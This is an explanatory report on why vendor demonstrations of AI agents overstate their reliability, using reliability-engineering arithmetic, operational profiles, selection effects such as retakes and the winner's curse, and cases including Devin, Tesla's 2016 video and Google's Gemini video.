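# Why demonstrations overstate the reliability of AI agents, and how to test against real usage

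## What a reliability claim says and what a demonstration shows

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools and acting on its surroundings. A customer-support agent, for example, reads a shopper's message, looks up the order in the shop's database, issues a refund and writes a reply. An agent's reliability is the probability that it does such work without failure, for given users and over a given amount of use. Vendors often present agents through demonstrations, live or on video, in which the agent completes a few tasks the vendor has picked. A successful demonstration proves that the agent can do those tasks, but finding out how often it will fail on a buyer's own work takes a different sort of test.

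The theory of such tests comes from software reliability engineering, a field with roots in the 1970s whose methods engineers have applied to telephone exchanges, aircraft and nuclear plants. They define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied this definition to large language models, the models that drive today's agents, and replaced the specified time with a number of future tasks.

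Newcomers often ask why reliability involves probability, a question Littlewood and Strigini (2000) address in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. A conventional program that fails on a given input in a given state will fail on it every time until someone fixes the program. But nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause failures or which inputs users will send, so users can't predict when failures will occur. Agents add randomness of their own, since the same request can succeed one day and fail the next with nothing changed.

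### Tasks, runs, failures and versions

A *task* is one complete piece of work, from the request to a defined end, and it is the unit in which testers count failures. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task; the same task can have many runs. The *success check* is the procedure that decides whether a run succeeded, and it may be a program, a human reviewer or a second model acting as judge. (Vocabulary varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, has "trial" for a run and "grader" for a success check.)

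A *failure* is a run that does not give the user the service required. Littlewood and Strigini recommend defining it by its effect on the user rather than by its cause. A shopper whose refund never arrives has suffered a failure, whether the model misread the message or the payment tool timed out. A success check can miss a failure. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its conversation by saying the flight is booked. The run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database, but a check that reads only the conversation would pass the run even if no reservation existed.

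A *version* is one fixed configuration of model, prompts, tools, permissions and settings. A test of an agent covers all of these together, and changing any of them makes a new version. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch. Few buyers of a support agent would go that far, but test results from last month's version apply to this month's only if someone can argue that the change between them does not matter.

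The last element is the *operational profile*, which lists the task classes and conditions met in use, each with its probability. A *task class* is a group of tasks of similar kind and difficulty. Estimating a profile takes separate work, but for the arithmetic we can assume the buyer has one.

### From task classes to a failure probability

The *failure probability* is the chance that the agent fails on a task drawn at random from the operational profile. If task class *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of use, and the agent fails on a fraction *pᵢ* of the tasks in that class, then

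*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

Take an invented online retailer whose support agent receives four classes of request:

| Task class | Share of use | Failure probability in the class | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Simple returns | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Disputed charges | 15% | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Unusual or combined requests | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |
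| All requests | 100% | | 7.2% |

The agent fails on about one request in fourteen (7.2%). Disputed charges and unusual requests are only a fifth of the traffic but account for roughly three quarters of the failures (5.5 of the 7.2 percentage points). Someone who watched the agent handle only order-status questions would see it fail once in a hundred requests.

The reliability over *N* tasks, meaning the chance of getting through all of them without a failure, follows from the same number:

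*R*(*N*) = (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a 7.2% failure rate, the retailer's agent has a 47% chance of handling ten requests in a row without a failure, a 22% chance of handling twenty, and less than a one in a thousand chance of handling a hundred. The agent can fail several times on any busy morning, even though a 92.8% success rate per task looks respectable.

The power formula assumes that each task is an independent draw from the same profile and that the outcome of one does not affect the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify this for language models by starting each task in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They exclude agent workflows in which memory or tool use links one task to the next, and say that such workflows need different models. The retailer's agent could easily have such a workflow. It might write a wrong delivery date into the order database at nine and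 repeat it to customers until noon, or the payment service might go down for an hour. The 7.2% can still be right as a long-run average, since the weighted sum does not need independence. But the failures would come in clumps, with more stretches without failures than the power formula predicts and some much worse stretches. Clumping also makes test results weaker evidence, because fifty failures with a single cause are closer to one observation than to fifty.

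*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an average success rate also cannot distinguish an agent that fails at random from one that fails predictably on certain tasks. The 20% failure rate on disputed charges could come from an agent that fails on any dispute one time in five, or from one that fails on every foreign-currency dispute and no others, if those are a fifth of the total. In the second case, the retailer could send the foreign-currency disputes to a person. The average also counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of a customer's account.

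Rabanser and colleagues therefore use "reliability" to mean a set of twelve metrics, separate from the success rate, that cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure outcome consistency, for example, they take the share of runs that succeed on each task, *p̂*, compute (2*p̂* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that fails every run of every task scores a perfect 1. This is sensible for a measure of repeatability, but it doesn't help a retailer who wants to know how many refunds will go wrong. Their tests of 15 models found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability as they define it. This report uses the word in its older sense, the probability of working without failure.

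### Why two buyers of one agent can see different rates

The weighted sum depends on the mix of requests as well as on the agent. Suppose a second retailer buys the same version of the agent, and its requests are 80% order status, 15% simple returns, 4% disputed charges and 1% unusual requests. If the failure probability for each class stays the same, the total falls to 2.7%, and the chance of ten requests without a failure rises from 47% to 76%. Both retailers could publish accurate figures for the same agent, but neither retailer would learn much from the other's figure.

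*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), a position paper that draws on software reliability engineering, has as its central argument that reliability depends on the user. Two users of the same program can encounter the same fault at very different rates, so an assessor has to state whose use a reliability figure covers. Users differ in what they require as well as in the tasks they give the agent. One retailer may be content when the agent hands a dispute to a human colleague, while another that bought the agent to save on staff may count every handover as a failure.

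Even within one class, the rate depends on how people write their requests. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, changed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The experiment did not measure how often real users write in the bad formats, so it doesn't provide a failure rate for real use. But because format can affect accuracy this much, it is risky to reuse the 4% for simple returns if it comes from a shop whose customers write differently.

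Measured accuracy also varies with task type. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, on two sets of reading questions. It answered 90.9% correctly on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on multiple-choice questions at high-school level. At those rates, a user with 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the study, which based its weights on the sizes of the test sets rather than on any record of use.

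The idea is old, but field evidence for it is thin. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, reports no known published study showing that a change in the distribution of inputs changes the number of faults users experience, and turns to data on programs written by coding agents for evidence. The effect still follows from arithmetic when an agent fails at different rates on different classes of input, because a shift towards the harder classes raises the overall failure rate. A buyer has to measure how much those rates differ for the agent in question.

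### Testing to find faults and testing to accept

Engineers test for two purposes, and the same pass rate means different things under each. They choose a *fault-finding test* because it is likely to provoke a failure, which they can then diagnose and repair. An *acceptance test* uses representative tasks to support a decision about future use. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and the driving exam. A good instructor has the learner keep repeating the manoeuvre that went badly, but an examiner who did that would learn little about how the candidate ordinarily drives.

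The classic form of acceptance testing is statistical testing. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines it as testing with cases that a random process generates with the same probabilities they would have in actual use. Littlewood and Strigini hold that only this kind of testing directly supports reliability estimates. It also helps with repairs, because it tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures before those that cause rare ones.

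Suppose the retailer's engineers build a test suite with equal numbers of tasks from the four classes, so that the hard ones get enough attention. The agent will fail about 19% of these tasks, compared with 7.2% in use. The suite serves its purpose, but 19% is not an estimate of the failure rate customers will see. One agent's scores can also differ widely between suites by design. Anthropic recommends that developers use "capability" suites of tasks the agent struggles with, where the pass rate should start low, and "regression" suites of tasks it already handles, where the pass rate should be nearly 100%. To estimate the probability of failure in use from deliberately unbalanced tests, an assessor has to reweight the results to match the operational profile.

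Counting the faults found does not measure reliability either. The best-known evidence is from Ed Adams, who examined the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products and sorted the faults by how often each would cause a failure. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) tabulates his results. The rarest class of faults, which would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, made up 33.4% of the total on average and between 31.2% and 34.3% in each product. Together with the next rarest class (once in 1,580 years), it accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. Faults that would each cause a failure at least once every five years accounted for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures.

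Zhao calculates that removing a hundred 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single five-year fault lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team that reports a hundred repairs may therefore have improved its product less than a team that reports one.

Adams's products were conventional programs, where engineers could trace a failure to a piece of code and count it. An agent's failures often can't be traced this way, which makes a count of "issues fixed" even harder to interpret. The lesson about frequency still applies. Eliminating every order-status failure would lower the retailer's total failure rate by half a percentage point, while halving the failures on disputed charges would lower it by 1.5 points.

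### What a complete claim contains

A reliability claim needs to be detailed enough for a second assessor to test the same thing. Zhao develops such a claim for an invented billing assistant, which reads a summary of the customer's account, answers questions, and can recommend passing the case to a person but cannot change the account.

| Part of the claim | Zhao's billing-dispute example |
|---|---|
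| Users | Customers whose requests follow a stated operational profile |
| Task unit | One billing-dispute conversation, ending in an answer, a handover, abandonment or a preset limit |
| Failure | Severity 3 or higher: for instance materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report of resolution |
| Version | One fixed configuration, including model, system prompt, retrieval, filters, permissions and routing |
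| Bound | Failure probability below 2.5% per conversation |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided |
| Period of validity | Until a review date, or earlier if the service, its users or the scoring change materially |

The buyer accepts the assistant only if the *upper confidence bound* on its failure rate is below 2.5%. That bound is the highest failure probability still compatible with the test results at the stated confidence, and how low it can go depends on the number of tasks tested. Suppose the tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. These results don't support acceptance, even though the estimate is below 2.5%, because a true rate above 2.5% could too easily have produced them. They also don't show that the true rate is above 2.5%. The buyer can run more tests or decline. All the figures are hypothetical, and Zhao does not recommend 2.5% as a threshold.

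The billing assistant is also simpler than most agents, and Zhao doesn't provide a full framework for agents, leaving that to later research. An agent that issues refunds can send the money correctly and still damage something along the way, so the definition of failure has to cover intermediate actions and side effects as well as the final reply. The profile has to include the state of the databases, which tools are available, and when a person steps in.

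The same table applies to a typical demonstration, in which the vendor shows the retailer's agent successfully settling a disputed charge. The audience can see the task unit and perhaps the version. But the vendor chose the customer and the dispute, so the result isn't based on an operational profile. Unless the vendor also discloses how many runs it made and how each one ended, the audience has no basis for a bound at any level of confidence.

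## How the choice of tasks, takes and versions inflates a demonstration

A vendor preparing a demonstration chooses which tasks to show, which recordings to keep and which version of the agent to run. Each choice can raise the success rate the audience sees, without anyone faking a result. We can calculate the size of the increase with simple arithmetic, again using the example of the retailer's agent, which has a 7.2% failure rate in use.

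### Choosing the tasks

Suppose the vendor makes up its demonstration from 80% order-status questions and 20% simple returns. The failure probability is the same weighted sum as before, with the vendor's shares *vᵢ* in place of the shares in real use:

*p*(demo) = Σ *vᵢpᵢ* = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

The demonstration overstates the true success rate by Σ (*wᵢ* − *vᵢ*)*pᵢ*, which is 5.6 points here. Leaving out disputed charges and unusual requests accounts for 5.5 of those points. If the vendor shows ten tasks, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.984^10, or 85%, compared with 47% for ten requests from the retailer's own traffic.

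A vendor can also select tasks within a class. If all the failed disputes are in foreign currency, a vendor who has noticed this can avoid showing a failure by using only home-currency disputes. And if the vendor has rehearsed every task and shows only the ones that work, ten successes are about equally likely from a good agent and a bad one. On ten requests from real use, an agent that fails 7.2% of the time is about 17 times as likely to succeed at all ten as one that fails 30% of the time, so ten successes there are strong evidence for the better agent.

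The launch announcement for Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, included results on both chosen and random tasks. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented seven examples of Devin's work, including a website, a repaired codebase and a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork, and Devin succeeded in all seven. It also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. At that rate, Devin would resolve all of seven random issues about once in a million tries. Most of the seven examples were other kinds of work, so the two rates did not have to match. But one was a SWE-bench issue, a bug in logarithm calculations, and it came from the roughly one in seven that Devin could fix. Unlike most demonstrations, this one also included the less flattering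 result from a random sample.

Users who brought their own tasks got results closer to the second figure. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a team at the company Answer.AI reported 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results from 20 tasks it gave the agent. The first two tasks succeeded: copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and building a planet tracker. If the 3 successes had been randomly ordered among the 20 tasks, the first two tasks would both have succeeded only about once in 63 times. A likelier explanation is that people try a new tool on something small first, in which case the team's first two results, like a demonstration, made the agent look more reliable than it was.

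All three successes came from the 11 tasks that involved new projects or research, and none from the 9 that involved existing code. Chance alone would produce that split about one time in seven, and the team reported finding no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. The team also chose the tasks and judged the results itself, and it counted one piece of research as a success although the code was not fully correct. Another buyer therefore could not assume the same 15% success rate. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes a similar result from a smaller trial at Liquid AI, where Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest of ten tasks. Both trials tested versions of Devin that are now about two years old.

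The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has brought a case over a mismatch between the task a product was built for and the task customers used it for. Workado sold a detector that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text, while customers submitted marketing copy, and that its accuracy on non-academic text written by AI was around 53%. A detector is not an agent, but the retailer's agent had the same mismatch. Workado settled the allegations. The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to August 28, 2025, bars it from making such accuracy claims unless it has, in the FTC's words, "competent and reliable evidence" for them.

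DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases on exaggerated AI claims since 2024. Seven of the last eight concern marketing to other businesses, including one from May 2026 against three companies that sold an "Active Listening" tool. The FTC also brought a case against Air AI, which allegedly told buyers that its tool could operate autonomously and replace employees (DLA Piper, *FTC's latest AI-washing case*, 2025). Its operators settled in 2026 for $18 million, most of which they will not have to pay because they lack the money, according to the AI Law Wiki. Both cases concern claims that the FTC considered deceptive regardless of what the vendors showed in demonstrations.

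### Keeping the best take

A vendor who records a demonstration can record it again if the agent fails. If a task succeeds with probability *s* on each run, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

The retailer's agent handles half of all unusual requests. With three takes per request, the vendor can show a success for up to 87.5% of them, and with five takes, up to 96.9%. If a take is as likely to succeed as to fail, the vendor needs only two takes on average to get a good one.

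Developers call this quantity pass@*k* and often report it for coding models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the usual way to estimate it. The tester makes *n* runs of a task, counts the *c* that succeed, and computes

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. With five successes in ten runs, for instance, 10 of the 120 possible sets of three runs are all failures, so pass@3 is 91.7%. (Putting the observed 50% straight into the first formula gives 87.5%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.)

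Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can have a model write three solutions, run automatic tests on them and keep one that passes. The retailer's customer gets one run, and a better second run does not bring back a refund that went to the wrong account. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between pass@1 and pass@*k* as solutions that an agent can produce but does not produce consistently. Recorded demonstrations sit on the wrong side of that gap for a buyer. (The opposite measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* runs succeed.)

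Extra takes help only where failures vary from run to run. If the failures on disputed charges are random, three takes raise the vendor's chance of a success from 80% to 99.2%. If they are exactly the foreign-currency disputes, three takes leave the figure at 80%. Real agents fall in between. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, includes three complete runs of one agent, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro working through the tool Claude Code:

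| Difficulty | Tasks | Average success of a single run | At least one success in three runs | Same, if all tasks in the row had equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 78% |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 63% |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 36% |

Keeping the best of three takes adds 15 to 19 percentage points to the apparent success rate in every row. On the hard tasks, this more than doubles the rate and is close to the most that three takes could add. On the easy tasks, the agent tended to fail on the same problems each time, so retakes added less than they could have. These figures are rough because there were so few runs.

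An agent's results can vary just as widely between runs of a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, ran several models three times each on an expense-reimbursement task. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Google's Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while the model Doubao scored 0.10 every time. A vendor could have made a good demonstration video from the best Qwen or Gemini run, but would have needed a different task for Doubao.

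Retakes can inflate a demonstration even when the tasks are representative. Suppose the retailer supplies requests in exactly the proportions it receives them, and the vendor may try each one up to three times. If failures are random from run to run, the failure rate viewers see drops from 7.2% to 0.75%, and the chance of showing ten successes in a row is 93%, compared with the 85% the vendor got by choosing easy tasks. Forbidding cuts helps somewhat, because a vendor who has to record ten representative tasks in one continuous take will need about two attempts with this agent, but about 35 with one that fails 30% of the time. A live demonstration allows only one attempt, though the vendor may still have chosen the tasks.

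The public did not hear about the bad takes behind Tesla's 2016 video of a self-driving car. The video shows a Model X driving through Californian streets and parking, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat "is not doing anything". In July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, testified about how the video was made. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Carpenter (2023) noted in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* that neither the video nor the company's public comments mentioned these failures.

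Besides doing retakes, the team had picked the route in advance and used a 3D map of it, so the task and conditions differed from what a buyer would get. The version differed too, as Elluswamy said the video did not show how the system performed in cars that customers could buy.

Choosing among passes through a whole benchmark has a smaller effect, because luck on hundreds of tasks partly cancels out. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above 1.5 points. A developer who makes three passes and publishes the best one would gain about 0.85 standard deviations, or at least 1.3 points, compared with the 37.5 points that three takes can add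 on tasks the agent completes half the time. But developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points as progress, and selection could account for a good part of those.

### Showing the best version

Before a demonstration, a vendor usually tries several configurations of the agent, with different models, prompts or tool settings, and shows the one with the best score. Suppose there are ten, all of them in truth equally good, each succeeding on 80% of tasks. The vendor tests each on 50 tasks. Luck spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

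σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 5.7 points

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning configuration scores on average 1.54 × 5.7 = 8.7 points too high. An exact calculation with whole numbers of successes gives 8.3. The vendor therefore advertises a success rate of 88% or 89% for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time for the buyer.

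Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. According to Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, when someone picks the best of *N* equally good items by a noisy score, the winner's score is too high by σ*m* on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The error grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With 200 tasks per configuration instead of 50, the retailer's vendor would overstate the score by about 4.4 points.

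Configurations are seldom equally good, so Arbuzov multiplies the overestimate by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose the real differences between the ten configurations are as large as the differences due to luck, so that λ is one half. The winner then scores about 12 points above the average configuration, of which 6 are real and 6 are luck. The vendor was right to choose that configuration but should not quote its score from this comparison.

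The figure of 8.7 points also holds only if the ten errors are independent. If all the configurations run on the same 50 tasks and fail the same ones, their errors are partly shared. The shared part does not affect which configuration wins, so the overestimate is smaller.

Companies can also select their best version for a public ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between pairs of answers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined the effect of letting a company test many variants in private and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points over no private testing. On the Arena's chess-style scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons. Some of such a gain can be real if the variants differ in quality, but a reader who sees only the published score cannot tell how much.

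Choosing between just two versions can inflate a demonstration. In a comparison from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. There were no repeated runs, so nobody could tell whether the lead came from more than luck on that task.

### Tuning on the tasks to be shown

Selection compounds when a developer repeats it on the same tasks. The developer runs the demonstration script, changes the prompt where the agent failed, runs the script again and keeps the change if the agent completes more tasks. Each round favors changes that help in general, but also changes that happen to suit those tasks.

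Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, automated such a loop. Small language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, for tasks such as sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then compared the final score on that set with accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The selection-set score was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

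The first revision of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, but most rewrites did harm, and after the first revision only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace. The loop could show steady progress while accepting some changes that made the system worse. Hu and Tang also found this overstatement in two existing tools for optimising prompts. With 16 items, it reached 26 points in GEPA and 7 in MIPROv2. These were not agent tasks and most of the models were small, so the size of the overstatement may differ for agents. It should still depend on the number of items, and a demonstration with ten tasks has fewer than the smallest set in their main study.

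Testing on fresh tasks solves most of the problem. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had not used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

An outsider usually can't tell whether tuning took place. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) then reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development, a connection the audience had not known about. The funding is not evidence that OpenAI tuned o3 on the benchmark.

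### Prepared conditions and hidden help

An agent's failure rate on a class of tasks is an average over the conditions in which those tasks arrive. Suppose one disputed charge in four involves an account with missing or contradictory records, and the agent fails on half of these and on 10% of the rest. Its failure rate on disputed charges is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. A vendor who builds only clean test accounts will show a 10% failure rate on the same kind of dispute. Fast servers, a payment service that never times out and a customer who writes in full sentences also lower the failure rate in a demonstration.

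Human help has a similar effect. If a person rescues a fraction *h* of the runs that would otherwise fail, the audience sees a failure rate of *p*(1 − *h*). Rescuing four failures in five would bring the retailer's 7.2% down to 1.4%. The lower figure is the relevant one if the buyer will have the same people available. The demonstration is misleading if the audience credits the agent alone with work that it and a person did together.

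Google's video "Hands on with Gemini", from December 2023, combined prepared inputs with undisplayed help. It appears to show a person talking to the Gemini model while drawing, playing games and doing magic tricks in front of a camera, with the model answering aloud. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google confirmed that its staff had in fact given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The video's description did disclose that Google had shortened the response times. (Gemini was answering questions here rather than acting as an agent, but the preparation worked as it would for one.)

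*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post that Google published alongside the video, lists the prompts. To get Gemini to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors, the team showed it the three hand positions together and hinted that it was a game. For the trick with a ball under one of three cups, they told the model where the ball started and gave two worked examples of a swap before asking about a third. In the video, Gemini seems to invent a geography game when asked for ideas, but the prompt in the post includes the rules of that game and examples of a wrong and a right answer.

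A Google vice president defended the video as "completely real", with parts shortened for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Gemini did produce the outputs, but someone moving cups in front of a phone that month would have given the model a different and harder task. Retakes may also have played a part, since Chen wrote that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swaps of two empty cups sometimes confused it. The post includes no count of these failures.

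### What a buyer can learn from selected evidence

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, no matter how many takes came before it. Elluswamy defended the Tesla video this way, testifying that its purpose "was to portray what was possible to build into the system." But a success is proof only for the conditions shown. Google's examples prove that Gemini could follow swapped cups from still pictures after some coaching, but not that it could do so from live video.

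A buyer who knows how the vendor selected what to show can sometimes learn more from it than from a random sample of the same size. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked whether the highest results from a larger batch are more or less informative than the same amount of random data. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* illustrates the question with an examiner who can either pick the exam questions at random or let the candidate choose favourites from a longer list.

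Kirkegaard (2017), in *Discussion of "Strategic Sample Selection"*, describes the model from an early draft. An evaluator must accept or reject something based on a researcher's experiment. The true quality θ is either high or low, and each result is *x* = θ + ε, where ε is random noise. The evaluator wants to minimize a weighted average of two errors, accepting when quality is low and rejecting when it is high. The evaluator sees either a random result or a selected one.

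Whether selection helps or harms the evaluator depends on the shape of the noise, specifically on its *reverse hazard rate*, which is the probability density of a result at *x* divided by the probability of a result no higher than *x*. If the ratio of this rate at a higher result to the rate at a lower one rises with true quality (the rate is then "log-supermodular"), selection always helps. If the ratio falls ("log-submodular"), selection always harms. Normally distributed noise meets the first condition, so selection helps. Di Tillio and colleagues also found plausible conditions under which the winning bids in an auction become less informative as the number of bidders grows, so the benefit has limits even in ordinary settings.

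The highest of ten normal draws is biased upwards, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single draw, which helps explain the result for normal noise. In the example of ten equally good configurations, a buyer who knows that the vendor is quoting the best score can subtract 8.7 points, and the corrected score will typically be off by 3.3 points. The score of one configuration picked at random would typically be off by 5.7 points. The average of all ten scores would be better still, typically off by only 1.8 points.

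Demonstrations mostly produce successes and failures rather than scores, and there the difficulty of the task matters. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, sees the outcome of one task, and accepts the agent if it succeeds. Counting both kinds of error equally, the buyer goes wrong this often:

| Task shown | Weak agent succeeds | Strong agent succeeds | Errors after one random run | Errors after the best of three runs |
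|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 5% | 30% | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| Routine | 50% | 90% | 30.0% | 43.8% |

Showing the best of three takes makes a demonstration of the very hard task more informative, because even a strong agent often fails a single run, and three takes make it more likely to succeed at least once while the weak agent still mostly fails. On the routine task, the same selection makes the demonstration less informative. The weak agent succeeds at least once in three takes 87.5% of the time, so a success hardly distinguishes it from the strong one. A failure would be very informative, since the strong agent fails three times in a row only once in a thousand, but a vendor would be unlikely to show it.

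To make these corrections, the buyer needs to know the number of attempts. When the vendor reports an 88% success rate on 50 tasks, the retailer's best guess at the true rate is about 88% if the vendor tried one configuration, about 79% if it tried ten equally good ones, and near 73% if it tried a hundred. The retailer can ask the vendor how many configurations it tried, how many takes there were, and which tasks it tried and left out.

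## Finding out how an agent will be used

So far the retailer has known that its four task classes make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of requests. A real buyer has to work out such figures, usually from incomplete records, and the agent's reliability depends heavily on them. *Driving Automated Open-Architecture Testing* (Luqi, Berzins and Dailey, 2009), a report on software testing for the US Navy, points out that a program that handles at least one input correctly and fails on at least one other can have any reliability from 0 to 1, depending on how often each input comes up. For the retailer's agent, the failure rate could be anything from 1% to 50%.

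Research on language models has mostly not addressed this problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the assessor already has an operational profile, and say that deriving one from real usage data raises new difficulties that need separate study. The most developed procedure for deriving a profile still comes from the telephone industry.

### Musa's procedure

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, introduced the operational profile with two colleagues in a 1987 book. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible, so that measured reliability would reflect actual use, according to Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*. A systematic way of building a profile followed from Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. The original procedure works down through five levels, from the organisations that buy a system to the individual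 operations it performs. The entries below are illustrations:

| Level | Call-forwarding service | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer types: who buys the system | Telephone companies | Large and small retailers |
| User types: who works with it | Subscribers, administrators | Shoppers, support staff |
| System modes: the circumstances of use | Normal traffic, overload, maintenance | Ordinary weeks, sale weeks |
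| Functions: what the user wants done | Forward a call | Settle a disputed charge |
| Operations: what the system does | Forward a voice call to a subscriber who has no pager | Refund a foreign-currency charge on a complete order record |

The analyst estimates each entry's share of use and multiplies the shares down the levels. Suppose sale weeks bring a fifth of the retailer's yearly requests, and disputed charges make up 27% of requests in those weeks and 12% in the others. The yearly share is then 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 12% = 15%. If the retailer looked only at an ordinary week, it would estimate 12%.

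Musa's course material uses an example called Fone Follower, adapted from an actual AT&T project. Subscribers ring the service and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times. The service forwards their voice calls and faxes to those numbers. If nobody answers a voice call, it goes to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives the whole profile:

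| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Entry of phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Audit of a section of the phone-number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
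| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Musa gave fax calls 15% of the test cases because they make up 15% of use. Testers also consider how critical an operation is. For example, few telephone companies would want to skip testing recovery from a hardware failure, even though it happens only once in a million operations.

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial based on Musa's courses, describes a later version of the procedure that has five steps and no separate levels for modes and functions. The analyst identifies who or what starts operations, lists the operations, reviews the list with experts, finds out how often each operation occurs, and divides each rate by the total. If the retailer receives 1,200 requests a week, of which 600 concern order status, 360 simple returns, 180 disputed charges and 60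 something unusual, the last step gives 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Williams estimates that the procedure takes about half a staff hour per operation, and a typical system has between 20 and several hundred operations.

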